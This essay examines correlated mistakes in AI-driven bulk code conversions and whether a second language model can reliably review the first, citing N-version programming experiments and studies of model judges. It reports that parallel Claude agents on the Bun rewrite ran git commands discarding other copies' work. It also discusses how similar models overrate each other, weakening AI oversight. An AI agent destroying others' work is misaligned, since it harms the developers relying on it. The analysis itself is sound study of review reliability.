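Bloomberg's engineers wrote seven automatic checks for oversights they had repeatedly seen the model make in earlier experiments, such as leaving old configuration in place or copying a file it should have linked to. This is good evidence that a model repeats particular mistakes in real projects, although Corchero and colleagues describe the oversights without counting them. Their merge figures don't show how common the oversights were either, because project owners had not decided on most of the pull requests when the study ended.

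For its C++ projects, Bloomberg limited the model to extracting the names of source files, libraries and settings from an old build file, then generated the new file from fixed templates. An engineer could correct a faulty template once for all the projects, and only the extraction could vary between runs.

Airbnb's experience suggests that many failures shared a cause. The first bulk run converted 75% of the files in four hours and left nearly 900 that failed the automatic checks. For each common problem among the failures, the engineers chose five to ten typical files, changed the prompt or scripts until those files passed, and reran the program on all the files still failing. After four days, fewer than 100 were left. But the program had also retried many of the difficult files 50 to 100 times, so some may have passed by chance rather than because of a better prompt.

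The engineers reran only the files that failed, which saved time. But if an early version of the prompt had also caused a silent error, the files containing it would have passed and would not have been rerun with the improved prompt.

Retrying until the checks pass also changes which errors remain. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a file has a 40% chance of being right, a 10% chance of containing a silent error and a 50% chance of failing a check. After enough retries, almost every file passes, and 20% of those contain a silent error. If harder files have a 5% chance of being right and a 5% chance of containing a silent error, the figure for them is 50%. This is why a file that needed 50 attempts deserves closer review than one that passed on the first.

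The Bun conversion produced a different kind of shared error. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had many copies of Anthropic's Claude working on the same files at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, several of them ran commands in the version control system Git that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including those of other copies. Because all the copies followed the same instructions, Sumner could correct them together by having the instructions changed to forbid such commands. After that, 64 copies could work in parallel.

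Anthropic reports that the new version of Bun passed the whole existing test suite before merging, and that 19 things that used to work were later found to be broken. All have since been fixed. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, as Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines of code, and there may have been fewer separate causes, since one misunderstanding could account for several faults.

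Newer conversions are even larger. Gergely reports in *We need to talk about migrations with AI* that two engineers at Uber used AI to move 600,000 tests to a new version of JUnit in four months, changing 1.25 million lines. He also reports that Asana, which makes project-management software, finished replacing Enzyme in two weeks for about $12,000 in model and infrastructure costs. These accounts cover time and money, so they can't be used to estimate how the errors were distributed.

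To measure the correlation, researchers would need a conversion with many similar call sites and someone to judge every edit. Running the same prompt several times would show which call sites went wrong every time and which only occasionally. Varying the prompt's wording and the model would show how many of the repeated errors came from each. The industrial teams had little reason to do this, since they wanted one good version of each file. Corchero and colleagues considered even a simpler controlled comparison too expensive on live products.

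### Checking a mixture of slips and clusters

Until someone measures this, it is safest to expect both scattered mistakes and clusters of the same mistake. Suppose a model converts 10,000 call sites and makes ten unrelated mistakes. If it also mishandles NumPy arrays at 30% of the 200 call sites where they occur, 60 more edits will all have the same fault.

With a fixed rule, a reviewer could find the fault by reading one edit that involved an array. Here, each such edit has a 70% chance of being right, so the reviewer would have to read seven for a better than 90% chance of seeing the fault at least once. After finding it, the reviewer should check all 200 array edits, because the 140 correct ones may look much like the 60 wrong ones. The reviewer would still have to find the ten scattered slips.

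Varied wording makes the cluster harder to recognise. Suppose the original code returns the largest measurement, or `None` if there are no measurements:

```python
if len(readings) == 0:
    return None
return max(readings)
```

A model asked to simplify this could write any of the following:

```python
# version 1
if not readings:
    return None
return max(readings)

# version 2
if readings:
    return max(readings)
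return None

# version 3
return max(readings) if readings else None
```

All three new versions contain the toy rule's mistake. If `readings` is an array holding a single zero, the original returns 0 and the new versions return `None`. Grouping edits by shape would put them in three groups, and a model could produce many more versions. Some groups might contain only one edit, so a common mistake would look like several rare ones.

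Grouping the edits by their old code works better, because the model's wording doesn't affect it. All three edits then fall into one group, and a reviewer can compare how the model handled the same task each time. A developer can also group edits by result, running each new version on the same awkward inputs and putting together those that give the same wrong answer. This takes more work, since each piece of code has to run, but it doesn't depend on how the code looks.

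### Correcting the prompt

Once the developers know what went wrong, they may correct the prompt and run the model again. If the tool applied a fixed rule, comparing the two runs would show only the corrections. But a model's second run may also reword edits that were already right and make new mistakes in files that had none. If it reworded 5% of 10,000 edits, the developers would have to read about 500 extra differences to check 60 corrections.

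A change to the prompt can also have side effects. Nikolov and colleagues found that listing many lines for the model to change sometimes gave worse results than pointing out one line and asking the model to apply the change to the whole file. Adding a warning about arrays might likewise change how the model treats ordinary lists. The developers would have to test the new prompt on files the old one handled correctly as well as on files it got wrong.

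Repeating the first run with the same model may not be possible. Bloomberg changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 during its project. Churilov requested a DeepSeek model by a general name that was supposed to mean version 3.2, but some replies from the same period were labeled as a different version.

It is usually safer to keep the first run's edits and correct only the faulty ones. If the faulty code has a regular form, a fixed rule can correct it. Otherwise, the developers can give the model just the affected files and reject any change outside the affected lines. This requires knowing which files the faulty prompt produced. Airbnb's program wrote a comment into each file to record which steps it had completed, and a similar comment could record the prompt and model versions.

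## Can a second model catch what the first one missed?

A project can have a second language model review the first one's edits. Suppose each model misses 10% of the faulty edits. If their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If both models miss the same ones, 10% still get through and the review catches nothing. In the 1980s, computer scientists similarly debated whether programs written by different people fail independently.

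### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the answer most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same Pascal program without discussing it. The program used radar data and 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results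 with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the specification.

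Avizienis and several former students objected that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. The critics also cited an experiment that had found only two pairs of identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had not reported how often this happened.

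*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment confirmed their result, and Kelly, one of their critics, co-wrote the paper. Independence was therefore a poor assumption, though a stricter way of working might still have reduced the number of shared faults.

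### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

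probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate of one program, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability p². The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the joint failure rate above p².

Suppose each of two versions fails half the time on the same 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and both fail on a quarter of that 1%, or 0.25% of all inputs. That is 100 times the 0.0025% (0.5% × 0.5%) expected if their failures were independent. In the first section's formula, the correlation between the two versions is about 0.5.

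A majority vote among three versions doesn't help here. At least two of them fail on half of the hard inputs, so the vote fails exactly as often as a single version. If 70% of versions failed on each hard input, the vote would be wrong on 78% of hard inputs, which is worse than a single version. A project can do better by running two versions and investigating every disagreement. It will then overlook a failure on at most 0.25% of inputs, half as many as with one version.

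*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends this model to teams that use different methods, and shows that the differences make joint failures less likely. For example, if one method leads to failures only on a certain 1% of inputs and the other only on a different 1%, the two programs never fail on the same input. A reviewer that works differently from the editor may therefore be more useful than one that works the same way.

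### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. Each of 23 models wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

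Using different programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code counts 429 joint failures in total, with 426 among the Pascal programs alone, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. Two or more programs in each language must therefore have failed on at least 416 of the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially difficult or ambiguous. The same problem can affect a bulk edit if the editor and the reviewer receive the same instructions. Google's prompt for enlarging ID numbers, for example, did not mention bit positions, so a reviewer with only that prompt would have had no special reason to check them.

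### Agreement on wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions offer a simpler way to compare many models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers that models had given on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
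|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs of models are more useful for choosing a reviewer. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture (the model's basic design) added about 8 points.

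More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Helm data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree in 60% of those cases, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree in about 74%. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so they may still be the best reviewers, but the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

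Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency, which allows for accuracy. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Error consistency counts only agreement beyond this level:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

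If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form, but it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The researchers had nine models judge written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the preference remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

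Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model accepts its wrong answer. A reviewer could approve a faulty edit for the same reason. But the judges in both studies had to rely on their existing knowledge, whereas a code reviewer can also run the program.

### Models as reviewers of refactorings

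In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 226 faulty Java refactorings from bug reports about Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. In 185 cases the new program did not compile, and in the other 41 the error was silent, meaning the program compiled but behaved differently. Each model received the whole program before and after the refactoring and had to decide whether the change was safe. To get credit for a silent error, it also had to write a test that ran on both versions and gave different results.

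| Model | Silent errors detected | Compilation errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38 of 41 (93%) | 144 of 185 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 of 41 (93%) | 174 of 185 (94%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 of 41 (93%) | 176 of 185 (95%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 of 41 (98%) | 185 of 185 (100%) |

The results for silent errors matter more, because a compiler finds the others anyway. GPT-OSS-20B, which ran on a desktop computer, detected silent errors as well as two much larger models did. But Phi-4-14B, another small model, detected only six of the 41.

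A model could notice a problem and still get no credit. GPT-5.4 attempted each silent error five times and failed in 20 of the 205 attempts, but it called the edit safe in only ten of these. In the other ten, it mistook the silent error for a compilation error or wrote an unsuitable test.

The settings made a large difference. With the temperature at zero, GPT-5.4 detected only 24 of the 41 silent errors and called 15 of the faulty edits safe. A project should therefore test a reviewer with the settings it will use for real edits. It may also see lower detection rates on its own code, because the test programs had at most 28 lines and the models may have seen the public bug reports during training.

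In a separate test on 50 correct refactorings, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected seven (14%) and GPT-5.4 two (4%), though GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in this test. Even a 4% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the edits are correct. If 10 of 10,000 edits are faulty, a reviewer that detects 93% of errors and has a 4% false alarm rate will reject about nine faulty edits and 400 correct ones. Reading those 409 edits is still far less work than reading all 10,000.

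False alarms were more common in the Python study by Oliveira and colleagues. The models received only a diff, which lists the changed lines and a little of the code around them. An expert who saw the same diffs judged that 64 of Rope's 217 edits changed the program's behaviour. Some caused silent errors, and others would stop the program when it ran. GPT-OSS-20B, using the most common answer from three runs, detected 91% of these 64 edits, and about a third of its alarms were false.

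GPT-5.2 Thinking rejected all 64 edits that the expert considered unsafe, but also 133 of the 153 that the expert considered safe. Some of these extra rejections were reasonable. For example, Rope had deleted a public method called `upper()`. The expert accepted this because the diff contained no calls to the method, while the model flagged the risk that code elsewhere might use it. But with 197 of the 217 edits rejected, a person would still have to read nearly all of them.

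When Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the diffs of 44 refactorings in large Java projects, it answered "unknown" for 18. A coding agent that could search the rest of the project might settle many of these cases, for example by checking whether anything still calls a deleted method.

### Tests written by the model that made the edit

Many projects also ask the model that made an edit to write tests for it. Suppose the model has made the toy rule's mistake in the previous section's function for finding the largest measurement, here called `largest`. It might then write these tests:

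```python
assert largest([]) is None
assert largest([3, 8]) == 8
```

Both tests pass, but neither uses a NumPy array. If the model overlooked arrays while editing, it may well overlook them again while testing. It could also include an array but take the expected answer from the new code:

```python
assert largest(numpy.array([0])) is None
```

This test passes on the new code and makes the bug look intentional, but it fails on the old code, which returns 0. Running each new test on the old code first would therefore expose the mistake. Differential comparison, which runs the old and new code on the same inputs and compares the outputs, would be safer still because the model would choose only the inputs. Neither check helps if the model never thinks of an input that triggers the bug.

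The number of faulty edits that get through depends on how often the tests miss the same cases as the edits. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 edits mishandle arrays. If a separate model writes the tests and omits arrays half the time, about 30 of the faulty edits will get through. If the editing model writes the tests and omits arrays 90% of the time, about 54 will.

Knight and Leveson discussed the same problem among human programmers. They cited a 1988 study of eight versions of a program, in which Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, because people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

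In the critics' own experiment, identical faults made up two of the 82 that the researchers removed before the programs were accepted, and two of 11 afterwards. These numbers are very small, but they also fit the idea that tests remove individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

Tests are more reliable for checking a reviewer's objections. When a reviewer objects that an edit changes the program's behaviour, it can supply a test that gives different results on the old and new code, as Gheyi and colleagues required. Developers can run the test without trusting the model that wrote it. A person may still have to decide whether the difference matters. In both of GPT-5.4's false alarms, the test showed a difference, but only by using reflection, a Java feature that can reach parts of a program that other code normally cannot.

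### Why a reviewer need not be independent

A reviewer is useful if it catches some of the errors that the editor missed, even if it misses others for the same reason the editor did. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result meant N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

Ron and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They took a majority vote within every possible group of three of their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell by two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. Their figures also imply that the group average would have been only about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently, so shared failures greatly reduced the benefit of voting.

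The Java study allows a similar comparison for reviewers. Gheyi and colleagues report how many of the 226 faulty refactorings both models in a pair got wrong in their first runs. The last column multiplies the two models' separate error rates:

| Reviewers | Both wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 2.3 |
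| GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.7 |

There are too few cases to tell whether the errors were correlated, but a second model did help. GPT-5.4 alone got 14 cases wrong. A single run of GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker model, would have caught all but one of them, while four more runs of GPT-5.4 would have missed six.

One of the cases that GPT-5.4 got wrong in all five runs was a NetBeans edit that produced `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`. Java does not allow this because the expression in brackets is a plain number, which has no methods. GPT-5.4 classified the edit as safe every time, while GPT-OSS-20B rejected it in all five runs. A compiler would also have rejected it, with very little computation.

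Using two reviewers also produces more false alarms if an edit goes to a person whenever either one rejects it. Of the 50 correct refactorings, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 would together have rejected between seven and nine, depending on how many they both rejected.

These refactorings all came from conventional tools, which do not share a language model's training. Neither the Java nor the Python study tested whether a model can find errors in edits by a similar model. The work on judges suggests that this would be harder, so the detection rates above may be too optimistic for bulk edits made by a model.

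Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates also doesn't give a guarantee, because the calculation assumes that they miss bugs independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Bulk edits usually don't need to be that reliable, so a project can at least measure how well its own editor and reviewer work together.

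Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. For a bulk edit, a project could collect 50 faulty edits the editing model made in the past and mix them with the edits awaiting review. If the reviewer catches all 50, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 6%. The planted errors should be real, because invented ones may include some that the editing model would never make and that the reviewer finds easy to spot.
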